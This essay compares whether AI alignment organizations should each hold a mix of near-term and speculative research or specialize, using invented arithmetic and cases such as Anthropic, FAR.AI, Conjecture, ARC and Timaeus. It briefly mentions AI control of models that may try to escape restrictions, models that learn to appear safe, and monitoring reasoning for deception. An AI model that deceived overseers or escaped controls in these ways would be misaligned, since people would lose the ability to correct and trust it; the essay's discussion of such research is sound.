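# Core and speculative alignment research: should each organization hold a mix, or should organizations specialize?

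## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, and on detecting when the systems don't. It is part of AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly map of the field by the consultancy Arb Research, defines AI safety as technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement of what researchers should work on, divides building trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, designing and implementing the system, and verifying that it meets its specification.

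Core alignment research should produce useful results within months, while speculative research will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it succeeded. Every organization can do some of each, organizations can specialize and leave the mix to the field as a whole, or funders can decide what the mix should be and pay for whatever is missing. Which arrangement is best is a separate question from how much speculative work there should be in total. Two people who both want a tenth of the field's work to be speculative can still disagree about which organizations should do it.

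### Core and speculative research

Core research is alignment work on methods that developers already use or are close to using, where researchers expect results within months or a couple of years. One example is post-training, in which AI companies adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text so that it gives more of the answers they want. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or a second model checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception. This is possible because many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer.

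Speculative research is unlikely to succeed and has a distant payoff or an unproven premise, but it would be very valuable if it worked. One example is agent foundations, whose researchers look for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, decision and abstraction, in the hope that a plan for aligning a very capable system could rest on them. Another is brain-like AGI safety (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Its premise is that human social and moral instincts come partly from particular hardwired brain circuits, which researchers could work out and then imitate. The approach depends on a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that nobody has invented yet. If advanced AI is built in some other way, much of the work may have little use.

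Whether research counts as core or speculative depends on when it is done. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, a post for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2017) called long-term AI safety inherently speculative. Her example of learning from human feedback was a paper that had taught an AI system to do a backflip. Training on human feedback is now a routine part of post-training. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, has been moving in the same direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a research team's turn toward problems it could test on today's models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it, into readable text. Interpretability research may therefore be core or speculative,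 depending on the method and the year.

The label also depends on who judges. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Each expert rated only familiar areas from a list of 105. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress, which is close to asking whether the work is core. The nine people who rated tools for monitoring AI agents gave similar scores, averaging 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability that tries to identify which parts of a network compute what, averaged 3.43 and 3.17, with more than five times the variance. Some raters must have put its importance near the bottom of the scale and others near the top. At most seven people rated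 it, so one or two different respondents could have changed the result, but an organization that asked its own staff to sort projects into core and speculative should expect similar disagreement.

A low tractability score is weak evidence that work is speculative. Some areas that the experts rated important but hard to advance in two years were plausible long shots, such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned. But the widest gap was for access control, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Access control is security engineering, which may need more money and time than the survey allowed for but is hardly speculative.

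### Who does the work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models and employ alignment researchers alongside the people who build the models. Dedicated nonprofits pursue one research agenda or a few related ones. Academic groups usually consist of a professor and students, and independent researchers often live on grants. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and do some research. Funders, such as Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, do little or no research themselves but decide which of the others can afford to do it.

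One research agenda can involve several of these actors. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to escape its restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues recount that the nonprofit Redwood Research developed it with philanthropic funding, and that Google DeepMind and staff of the UK AI Security Institute later endorsed it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that some institutions have expertise or structures that suit them to particular research. They suggest that universities may be a good home for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

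### Whose ratio?

Companies that want a mix of safe and risky projects often use a fixed ratio. The best known is 70-20-10, with 70% of effort going to improving existing products, 20% to expanding into neighbouring businesses and 10% to attempting something wholly new. In *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio*, Nagji and Tuff (2012) found that companies with roughly this split tended to outperform their peers in share price, but warned that it was an average and did not guarantee success.

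Nagji and Tuff give three allocations that made sense for the firms concerned: 80-18-2 at a leading consumer goods company, 45-40-15 at a midstage technology firm and 70-20-10 at a diversified industrial company. Their unweighted average is 65-26-9, which is close to the famous 70-20-10, although only the industrial company follows that ratio. A ratio should therefore come with a statement of whom it applies to. "Ten percent speculative" could be a rule for every lab and nonprofit, or it could describe a field in which hardly any organization is near ten percent.

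A simple identity connects the two readings. Suppose organization *i* has *nᵢ* alignment researchers and a speculative share *sᵢ*, and the whole field has *N* researchers. Then the field's speculative share *S* is

*S* = (*n₁s₁* + *n₂s₂* + … + *nₖsₖ*) / *N*

The overall speculative share is the average of the organizations' speculative shares, weighted by size, so a large organization's share affects it much more than a small one's.

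In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 700 work in labs and 300 work elsewhere, and 10% of all researchers do speculative work. If the field is uniform, every organization has 10% of its researchers on speculative work. If the field is divided, the share is only 2% in labs and about 29% elsewhere. The labs then double in size, while the number of researchers elsewhere and every organization's speculative share stay the same.

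| Invented field | Speculative researchers in labs | Speculative researchers elsewhere | Field's share | Field's share after labs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 170 of 1,700 (10%) |
| Divided | 14 of 700 | 86 of 300 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 114 of 1,700 (about 6.7%) |

Before the labs double in size, the speculative share of the whole field is 10% under both arrangements. Afterwards it is still 10% in the uniform field, but it has fallen by a third in the divided field without anyone deciding that it should. To get back to 10%, the organizations outside the labs would have to double as well or raise their own speculative share from 29% to about 47%, or the labs would have to raise theirs from 2% to 6%. If instead the outside organizations had doubled and the labs had stayed the same size, the divided field's speculative share would have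 risen to about 14%.

After the labs double, the divided field has 114 people on speculative work, more than before, but their share of the field has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. The smaller share is not a problem if speculative work just needs a certain number of people. But if it should get a tenth of the effort however large the field is, the field is now 56 speculative researchers short.

The weights are open to dispute because they depend on who counts as an alignment researcher. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff are, "in some sense", doing the kind of work that post-training teams do at most labs. If 500 such people were added to the invented field of 1,000, and all of them did core work, the speculative share would fall from 10% to 6.7% although nobody had changed jobs. A target for the field's speculative share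 therefore means little until the people setting it agree on whom to count.

### Why a field would want a mix at all

The usual argument for a mix comes from investment. An investor who puts everything into one share may lose everything, so sensible investors spread their money and accept a somewhat lower average return in exchange for less variance (a smaller gap between good and bad outcomes). Hendrycks and Woodside applied this argument to AI safety in their 2022 "Pragmatic AI Safety" posts. They argued that if a field puts all its resources into the option with the highest expected value and that option doesn't work, the field fails. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* treats their view as one of the main methodological positions on AI risk.

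An interpretability researcher replied under the post that the analogy to investing was mistaken, because investors dislike variance for its own sake, while people who work on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. They have no reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for less variable results. On this view, what matters is how much each additional person adds to an agenda and what each person is good at.

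The objection is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 researchers and two agendas, either of which would prevent a catastrophe if it succeeded. Agenda A has an 8% chance of success with 50 people and a 10% chance with 100. Agenda B has a 4% chance with 50 people. The chance of preventing the catastrophe is 10% with everyone on A, and about 11.7% with 50 people on each, if the two agendas succeed or fail independently. Splitting is better even though it slightly raises the variance of the outcome, because an event with an 11.7% chance is less predictable than one with a 10% chance. The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns, since the second 50 people would add only two percentage points to A's chance of success but four to B's.

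However, returns do not always diminish. The same researcher expected them to increase at first, because doing research alone in a field is very hard, and was unsure where they would start to diminish, given how small safety research is compared with machine learning as a whole. Alignment work might not even reduce risk until it is fully mature. If agenda A had a 2% chance of success with 50 people and still 10% with 100, the split would lower the total chance to about 6%, and the field should put everyone on A.

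The value of information is a stronger reason for a mix, and here the critic was inclined to agree with Hendrycks and Woodside. Nobody knows the real chances of agendas A and B. A few people who work on B for two years may learn that it is hopeless, or that it is much more promising than A, and then others can move. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that safety researchers had long put a very large part of their effort into reinforcement learning, which looked both promising and more general. Few worked on the rest of deep learning, which later turned out to be at least as promising. The example has the benefit of hindsight, and some neglected approaches surely deserved their neglect, but it does show what a field gives up when nobody is in a position to notice a better option. Information has value only if someone acts on it, so this argument favours small, early efforts and people who are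 free to move. It doesn't support keeping a fixed percentage regardless of what those efforts find.

Krakovna had reached a related conclusion in 2017. Research teams make different assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble present systems, whether to specify a goal directly or have a system learn it from data, and whether advanced AI will be a single agent or an assembly of separate modules. Because nobody can be sure which assumptions are right, Krakovna argued that different teams should work under different ones, so that at least some prove useful. A line of research is then worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of agents. Its research was controversial, but Krakovna considered it quite useful because it combined assumptions that no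 other group was exploring.

The criterion depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". An assumption may be neglected because it is implausible, and coverage alone doesn't determine how many people should work on it. Still, unlike a fixed ratio, the criterion makes a project's value depend on what everyone else is doing. By this standard, MIRI's work would have been less valuable if three other groups had shared its assumptions.

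Hendrycks and Woodside argued that a single researcher may do best to specialize and bet on one approach, while the field as a whole should spread its effort. Organizations fall between the two. A nonprofit of ten people is much like an individual, and a lab with several hundred alignment researchers is more like a small field, so the general case for a mix does not settle whether the mix should exist within each organization or across organizations.

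Supporters of organization-level balance want every organization to keep a mix of core and speculative research. Supporters of field-level balance want organizations to specialize by comparative advantage, with each doing the kind of research that requires it to give up the least of the other kind. Only the field as a whole would then have a mix. Others would leave the balance to funders, who can look across the whole field and pay for the speculative research it lacks.

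## The case for a mix inside every organization

Supporters of a mix inside each organization think that doing core and speculative research together gives an organization something that a field of specialists would lose. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for such a mix at a frontier lab. The company found it very hard to predict how AI systems would behave, even in the near future, so it did not want to base its research on one view of how difficult safety would be. It thought safety could prove anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three scenarios.

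| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic's research would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely enough | Help developers build useful systems and show that they are safe |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and check that the remaining risk is low |
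| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Show that safety methods fail, and give the world evidence for stopping |

In the optimistic scenario, training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, might already be enough. Anthropic did not know which scenario was real, and warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It therefore wanted better techniques for making systems safe and better ways of telling how safe a system is, because both would be useful in all three scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario the techniques would fail, but their failure would be evidence that nobody should build very powerful systems.

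Anthropic called this a portfolio approach. Some of the work was close to practical use, such as extensions of Constitutional AI and automated red-teaming (using AI to search for inputs that make a model misbehave). Mechanistic interpretability was much further off, and Anthropic described it as a "big, risky bet". Anthropic hoped researchers might one day audit a neural network much as programmers review code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there were none.

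Anthropic wanted interpretability to fill a gap that its core research would leave. Suppose better training produces models that behave well even on tests designed to tempt them into misbehaving. Either the models are safe, or they have learned to appear safe. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be very difficult with interpretability and almost impossible with other approaches. On this reasoning, the better a lab's core research goes, the more it needs speculative research like interpretability, which gives it a reason to do both beyond spreading risk.

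Work that fits together this way can be split between organizations, with a lab training the models and a nonprofit inspecting them. But a lab needs to know which scenario it is in when it decides whether to train and release each new model, and it can't count on an outside group having chosen the right question a few years earlier. That is a good reason for a frontier lab to hold a mix, but it doesn't apply to a ten-person nonprofit that releases no models. It also doesn't determine what the ratio should be, and Anthropic gave no percentages.

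Anthropic's portfolio was also narrower than the field's. The company allowed for theory, but it expected research grounded in experiments to matter most and considered experiments on large models essential. If every organization held a similar mix, perhaps none would work on agent foundations or brain-like AGI safety.

### FAR.AI and Conjecture

Two independent organizations that began work in 2022 also chose several agendas at once. One was FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) contrasts the organization's "diverse portfolio" with the approach of safety labs that bet on a single direction. FAR.AI looked for agendas that were too large for an academic group or an independent researcher and did not fit the interests of for-profit companies. It would try several and then put more people on the ones that worked. According to *2023 Alignment Research Updates*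 (2023), its agendas fell into three areas: robustness (whether systems keep working when someone tries to make them fail), better ways for AI systems to learn what people value, and methods for evaluating models.

FAR.AI had only five technical staff at the time, fewer than two per area, although it often worked with researchers elsewhere. Supporters of specialization would ask whether any of the three areas had enough people to make progress.

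FAR.AI kept its portfolio and grew. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports funding commitments FAR.AI received in 2025 and a plan to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. At least one early project also lasted. In 2023 a FAR.AI researcher was just starting to study how neural networks learn to plan, and interpretability research on planning was still part of the organization's strategy in 2025, when its chief executive, Adam Gleave, discussed it in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

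FAR.AI's description of itself has changed, however. In 2023 it wanted to incubate early-stage approaches. On its current home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it still offers researchers room for ambitious and uncertain work, but puts more emphasis on getting safety methods into use, for example by testing frontier developers' models before release. Perhaps some of the early approaches matured, as FAR.AI had hoped, or perhaps it moved toward work that funders and developers value sooner. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

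The other organization, Conjecture (2022), launched in London as a for-profit company with venture capital. It planned to develop new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability methods that would work on very large models, and a history and philosophy of alignment that would revisit ideas researchers had dropped too soon. It would also host independent researchers and run an incubator for new agendas. The founders expected that "one integrated organization" could pursue neglected bets and get conceptual and experimental researchers to work together. In *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), co-founder Connor Leahy said that in five years the company should be able to use a billion dollars to set up many teams of three to ten people working on parallel bets.

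Conjecture began to narrow its research within eight months. In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The incubator, Refine, had run a pilot programme with five participants but had not produced the radically different agendas Conjecture wanted, and the company had no plans to repeat the programme. Conjecture still believed that larger portfolios of bets offered the best chance of success, but it had limited money, so it decided to combine its work on interpretability, language models, epistemology and research tools into a single agenda.

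By February 2024, Conjecture had about 20 staff and its first business customers. Leahy (2024), who ran the company until 2026, wrote in *Conjecture: 2 Years* that it had ended its phase of broad exploration and was now "all in" on Cognitive Emulation, an attempt to build controllable AI systems by breaking thinking into small, reliable steps like those of a person.

FAR.AI kept its portfolio and found the money to enlarge it, while Conjecture gave its portfolio up, at first mainly for lack of money. These cases show that an organization of ten or twenty people may be unable to afford a mix it believes in. Two cases are too few to establish whether mixed organizations do better research, a question that researchers have tried to answer with data from ordinary companies.

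### Passing results between teams

When one organization runs several agendas, one team's results can become another team's starting point. FAR.AI's robustness researchers found that KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, was vulnerable to opponents built to exploit its weaknesses. Its interpretability researchers then began to look inside such programs for the computations that cause this vulnerability, hoping to repair the networks by editing, retraining or redesigning them. Anthropic similarly wrote that without earlier work on human feedback, it could not have done its work on Constitutional AI, tests written by AI models, automated red-teaming or debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer.

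The AI researcher Ethan Perez used this argument against Conjecture in the question session that adamShimi hosted. Perez asked why the founders had not joined an existing organization. He said that other safety groups already had the infrastructure for large models, and that having many organizations made it harder for alignment researchers to communicate. Communication would be even harder if Conjecture kept its results private by default, as it intended to. Leahy replied that the founders' agenda was too different from those of existing groups, and that newcomers could not expect an established organization to give them a team for their own ideas. Conjecture would instead set up communication channels with other organizations.

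Leahy's reply identifies a drawback of doing all the research in one organization. Teams there may communicate better, but someone has to decide which teams exist, and an unusual agenda may never get a team.

Results also move between organizations more easily than Perez's question suggests. Knowledge about training from human feedback reached Anthropic through research published by 2017, four years before the company existed. Some of its interpretability researchers brought their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. They had discovered understandable circuits in vision models before they joined, and then extended the approach to small language models.

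Sharing an office can help too. FAR.AI runs a coworking space in Berkeley. In 2023 it had about 40 members, most from four organizations, who shared meals, short talks and a weekly seminar. FAR.AI also let partner organizations use its computing cluster. Conjecture found other alignment labs more eager to coordinate than it had expected, and benefited from their workshops and comments.

After talking to many interpretability researchers, Conjecture concluded that a lot of knowledge was in short experiments and unpublished work. A colleague might hear about a failed experiment over lunch, but so might a visitor or someone from another organization in the same building. Two teams in a lab with several hundred alignment researchers may know less about each other's failures than two small nonprofits that share a kitchen.

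Shared employment matters most when the knowledge is secret. Anthropic generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, and it argued that access to a finished model through an interface was not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or reinforcement learning. A researcher who needs a frontier model's internal numbers, or the details of how a lab trained it, usually has to work there or have an agreement that gives similar access. This is a strong argument for keeping speculative interpretability near core research, but a much weaker one for agent foundations, because a mathematician trying to define agency needs none of the lab's secrets and can publish the result.

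### Moving staff when an agenda fails

Most long shots fail, so a field that funds many of them needs an easy way to end them. In an organization devoted to one agenda, admitting failure may put everyone's salary at risk, so the staff have a reason to keep going after the evidence has turned against the agenda. If they do stop, they must raise money for something else or look for other jobs. A broad organization can close the project and give its staff other work the following month. FAR.AI built its model on moving between projects in this way, and Anthropic called its research plans short-term bets it was ready to change as it learned more.

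Suppose, for illustration, that ten agendas each employ five people for two years, for a total of 100 researcher-years, and eight of the agendas fail. If the 40 people on the failed agendas each lose six months finding new funding or a new job, the field loses 20 researcher-years, equal to a fifth of the time spent on the research. If an employer with a mix of research can reassign them within a month, the field loses little more than three.

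Conjecture's experience supports part of this. Raising money from the usual alignment funders took much longer than Conjecture expected and took up senior staff time. The company also spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which slowed the research. Once it had money, it could go through a series of dead ends and settle on Cognitive Emulation without having to close and start again.

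But Conjecture had several agendas when it ran into these fundraising problems, so breadth did not protect it. An organization with only one agenda can still change direction and move its people freely if funders have not tied its money to particular projects. A broad nonprofit that depends on project grants may have to ask a funder's permission to reassign a single researcher. Supporters of a mix are right that mobility is valuable, but a funder could provide much of it by giving specialists unrestricted grants and a year or so to change course.

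Mobility also has a drawback for speculative research. A project that needs many years to produce results will look much like a failure for most of that time, and a manager who can quickly close failed projects can just as quickly close slow ones that would have succeeded. In the invented example, quick reassignment saves about 17 researcher-years. But if all the value lies in the two agendas that would have succeeded, and a manager closes one of them too early, the field loses half the value of the effort. Managers are likely to favor core research, because it often improves a company's products and speculative research rarely does. Conjecture's exploration ended with an agenda that customers wanted to buy, and Anthropic has since changed its interpretability priorities.

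### Keeping the ability to judge outside work

Even if other organizations do the speculative research, a lab must be able to use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a company's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They suggested that it depends largely on what the company already knows about related subjects. Earlier studies had shown that companies with their own research and development were better at using outside information, so Cohen and Levinthal thought absorptive capacity might be a by-product of doing research.

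Suppose a small nonprofit finds a new way to detect deception in a model's internal computations. For a frontier lab to use the result, someone there has to notice it among hundreds of others and see that it might be important. The lab's researchers then have to understand it well enough to reproduce it on their own models, and the teams that train and monitor those models have to change what they do. A lab that has stopped all work on the subject could fail at any of these steps. It would also be bad at hiring people with the missing expertise, because nobody there could tell a good candidate from a bad one.

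The evidence comes from for-profit companies, and it doesn't show that research itself creates the ability. Companies that do research may employ more people who read widely and know others in their field. The mechanism is still plausible for alignment, because speculative results rarely come in a form that a lab can use immediately.

If the divided field imagined earlier had seven labs of equal size, each would have 100 alignment researchers, two of them doing speculative work. Two people can read papers, attend workshops and tell their colleagues which results deserve attention, which is much of the first step. But they can do this only for subjects related to their own. For example, an expert in agent foundations has no special ability to judge a claim about the brain circuits behind social instincts.

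Two specialists may also be wrong, or hold unusual views, since the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues disagreed widely about feature and circuit analysis. A lab with only one specialist might ignore good work for years if that person is a sceptic, or pursue every new result if they are an enthusiast. Five or six specialists who argue with one another would be safer. A small lab could get some of the same benefit by paying outside researchers to review its judgments or inviting them to spend a few months there.

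The later steps depend less on how many speculative researchers a lab has than on how close their subject is to their colleagues' work. Engineers who work on core monitoring already know much of what they need to understand a new interpretability method, so two specialists might be enough to get it into use. Hardly anyone on a post-training team has the same background for the mathematics of agency, so only two specialists in that field could probably recognize an important result but would struggle to get the lab to act on it.

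The argument from absorptive capacity therefore supports a minimum number of people for speculative research rather than a percentage of staff. That number depends on how many speculative subjects a lab wants to follow and how unfamiliar they are. A lab that doubles in size does not need twice as many people to judge the same outside research. Each lab could meet this need with a small group and leave most speculative work to others, so someone who favours balance across the field can accept the whole argument.

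### Using unexpected findings

Speculative research often produces something other than what the researchers were looking for. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that this gives companies with a broad range of technologies more reason to pay for basic research, meaning research that seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. A company can profit from a discovery only if it can use, sell or license it. Nobody knows in advance where a basic discovery will be useful, so if a company has a narrow range of technologies, the benefit will probably fall outside its business. A company with a broad range is more likely to have a use for the discovery.

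Nylon is an example. Researchers at the chemical company DuPont found that they could draw filaments out of a molten polymer by dipping a rod in it and pulling the rod away. The project then focused on the filaments. Nylon was used in textiles, cars and military equipment, all industries in which DuPont had operations.

A frontier lab is similarly broad. It trains, tests and monitors models, protects them from theft and sells access to them. If an interpretability project fails to explain how a model reasons but reveals when the model is guessing, the lab can use that finding in several parts of its work. A nonprofit that works only on the original question might note the finding but not use it.

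However, Nelson was explaining what a company can gain for itself. Alignment researchers mostly want useful findings to be used, and care much less about who uses them. If the nonprofit publishes its curious finding, any lab can use it if someone there recognizes its value. Nelson's reasoning can even be an argument against relying on companies, since private profit gives them too little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly benefits others. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) described the original paper as a period piece, from a time when economists were only beginning to analyse how technology advances.

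Broad organizations keep some advantage even when findings are published, because someone must first notice that a finding is worth publishing. An interpretability researcher who stumbles on a sign that a model is guessing may not know that another team badly needs one, but is more likely to find out if that team is nearby. This advantage comes from working on many problems, though, and a frontier lab would have it even if all of its alignment research were core. A ten-person nonprofit that moved one person to a speculative project would still have few uses for an unexpected finding.

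## The case for specialized organizations in a balanced field

In February 2026, OpenAI argued for a version of field-level balance in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, and explained what research it hoped outsiders would do.

OpenAI argued that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It focuses much of its own work on methods that can keep up as models improve, and it wants this work to stay close to the teams that build and release the models. But it wrote that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many useful kinds of inquiry. It wanted independent teams to test other assumptions and pursue conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that might not fit any one organization's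 plans. Progress toward AGI may also depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. If today's main methods then stop working, the field will need outside research that did not rely on those methods.

However, OpenAI was describing its own share of the duty. A company benefits from doing the research that improves its products and leaving the rest to others, so OpenAI's statement is weak evidence that this division is best for the field. OpenAI's other support for outsiders also doesn't fit the statement well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI prefers empirically grounded proposals for its five-month fellowship and expects each fellow to finish with something like a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Five months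 is a short time for speculative research, and most of the priority areas, such as safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, are core research, which OpenAI's own staff can do with better access.

### Comparative advantage

An organization can have a comparative advantage in a task without being the best at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has ten lab researchers and ten academics. In a year, each lab researcher can produce either 6 units of core research or 2 units of speculative research, while each academic can produce 1 unit of either. The lab researchers are better at both kinds of work, but the academics have a comparative advantage in speculative research because they give up only 1 unit of core research for each speculative unit, while the lab researchers give up 3.

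A lab researcher gives up three units of core research for each unit of speculative research, while an academic gives up only one. The field therefore gets more research in total if academics do the speculative work.

| Who does what | Core units | Speculative units |
|---|---|---|
| Each side puts 8 people on core work and 2 on speculative work | 56 | 6 |
| The lab does only core work, the academics only speculative work | 60 | 10 |
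| The lab does only core work, 6 academics do speculative work and 4 do core work | 64 | 6 |

With full specialization, the field gets more of both kinds of research. In the last row, it uses the whole gain for core research and produces 8 more core units than in the first row, with the same speculative output. Six people do speculative work instead of four because academics are slower at it, so anyone who measured the balance by counting people would wrongly conclude that the field had become more speculative.

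Specialization also has a limit in this example. If the field wants 14 speculative units, the ten academics can't produce them all, and two lab researchers have to help, giving up 12 core units between them. The result depends entirely on the ratios. Suppose the speculative work is interpretability on frontier models, and an academic without access to them produces only 0.2 units a year. The academic then gives up five core units for each speculative one, compared with three for the lab researcher, so the lab should do it. The field therefore has to work out comparative advantage for each agenda, and nobody has measured the real rates.

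The case for specialization is easiest to see when the people who take up speculative work would otherwise have done no alignment research. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit announced in September 2026, plans to recruit such people. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI would bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, that July. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman said that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they don't know. A number theorist would probably be slow at improving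 a lab's monitoring software, but may be as likely as anyone to find a definition that alignment researchers have missed.

MAISI will work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, but it doesn't belong to a university or company. It will first teach its recruits the existing theories. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

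In July, Tsimerman announced that he was going to OpenAI and said that the best place for him to work on AI safety was inside a machine learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By September he had co-founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. The two choices may be compatible, because a lab can readily employ one famous mathematician but has less reason to take in thirty for a semester and let them look for a problem. Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that MAISI also intends to work with OpenAI and other labs.

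### Critical mass

Some agendas make no progress until several people work on them together. Suppose ten organizations each have 20 alignment researchers and assign two of them to speculative work. If an agenda needs a team of five, none of the organizations can pursue it, although the field has 20 people who want to do such work. If the same 20 people worked in specialized organizations, they could form four teams. In both cases, 10% of the field's researchers would do speculative work.

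The ten pairs could try to form teams without changing employers, but each would need its employer's permission to share results and to keep working on the joint agenda when the employer's priorities changed.

Critical mass is mainly a problem for small organizations. At 10%, an organization needs 50 alignment researchers to have one team of five, while a lab with 300 could have six teams. The threshold also varies by subject. A mathematician may make a lot of progress alone, while a group that trains its own models also needs engineers. Five is an invented number, but real specialists have started at about that size. Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023 to apply one mathematical theory to neural networks, began with four people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical nonprofit in Berkeley, had eight employees according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care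 ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which draws on a New York Times report. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, MAISI plans to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September, which would be enough for 6 to 20 teams of five.

Larger teams explore fewer ideas in total, since the four teams can pursue only four agendas where the ten pairs might have pursued ten. If nobody knows which agenda is promising, a few months of work in pairs could be a better way to find out, and the pairs whose agendas still look promising could then combine. Critical mass matters most after that early stage, when a team has to turn a promising idea into a result.

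### One agenda and one standard of success

A specialized organization can also judge all its work by one standard. Core and speculative research make progress in different ways, and a manager responsible for both has to compare them. A monitoring team may report that it catches more bad behavior than it did last quarter, while a theory team may report that it has ruled out several ideas. The theory team's result may be just as valuable, but the manager will find it harder to defend when both teams want the same money or new hire.

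The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a standard that few mixed organizations could adopt. Its staff reject an alignment algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it would eventually fail. This lets them dismiss most ideas without building anything. ARC admits that the method may miss workable strategies that depend on some important structure in real models. A lab about to release a model can't be so strict, because it might have to reject every method it has.

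ARC is currently trying to explain a neural network's behavior from its weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers usually learn how a model behaves by running it on many inputs, but those inputs may not trigger a catastrophic behavior that is very rare. ARC wants to calculate from the weights how often such behavior would occur, and then train the model to make that rate acceptably low.

As a first step, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for methods that estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that ARC has such a method for one simple type of network, on average over possible weights. Everyone at ARC can judge a new method by the same test, which is whether it beats sampling. Real models are harder because training gives them structure that random weights lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand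 even one non-trivial example. Continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag", according to the post.

A narrow agenda makes it easier to divide the work and hire for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can ask one academic to extend its method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and another to apply it to a problem from physics. Each contributes knowledge that ARC would otherwise have to acquire. According to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC offers visits of one to three months to test whether a researcher suits the work, and expects to invite a third to a half of the visitors to stay. Both sides should learn more from a few months on the actual problem than from interviews.

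But specialists leave gaps. ARC's plan needs a mathematical account of what behavior to reward, and its staff have spent very little time on that recently. The post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Another part, dealing with real-world data, still requires too much background to hand over to academics. A specialist's work can therefore be useless unless someone eventually fills the gaps, and balance across the field doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for filling them.

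Timaeus is another example of a clear standard. It set out to use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to relate what a model learns to how its error changes as its weights change. Its first progress report listed its main uncertainties, including whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities for large enough models and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic ones. If the answers had been no, Timaeus would have lost its reason to exist.

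The answers were encouraging. In a review of 2024, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, as it had predicted, and that its techniques worked on models with billions of parameters, but it had not yet shown that any of this made AI safer. By then it had eight staff and around $2.5 million for 2025, up from an initial budget of $145,000. It had also begun to diversify, including through a new project with the UK AI Security Institute to study whether the theory could help detect when a model does well on a test only because it has memorized the answers.

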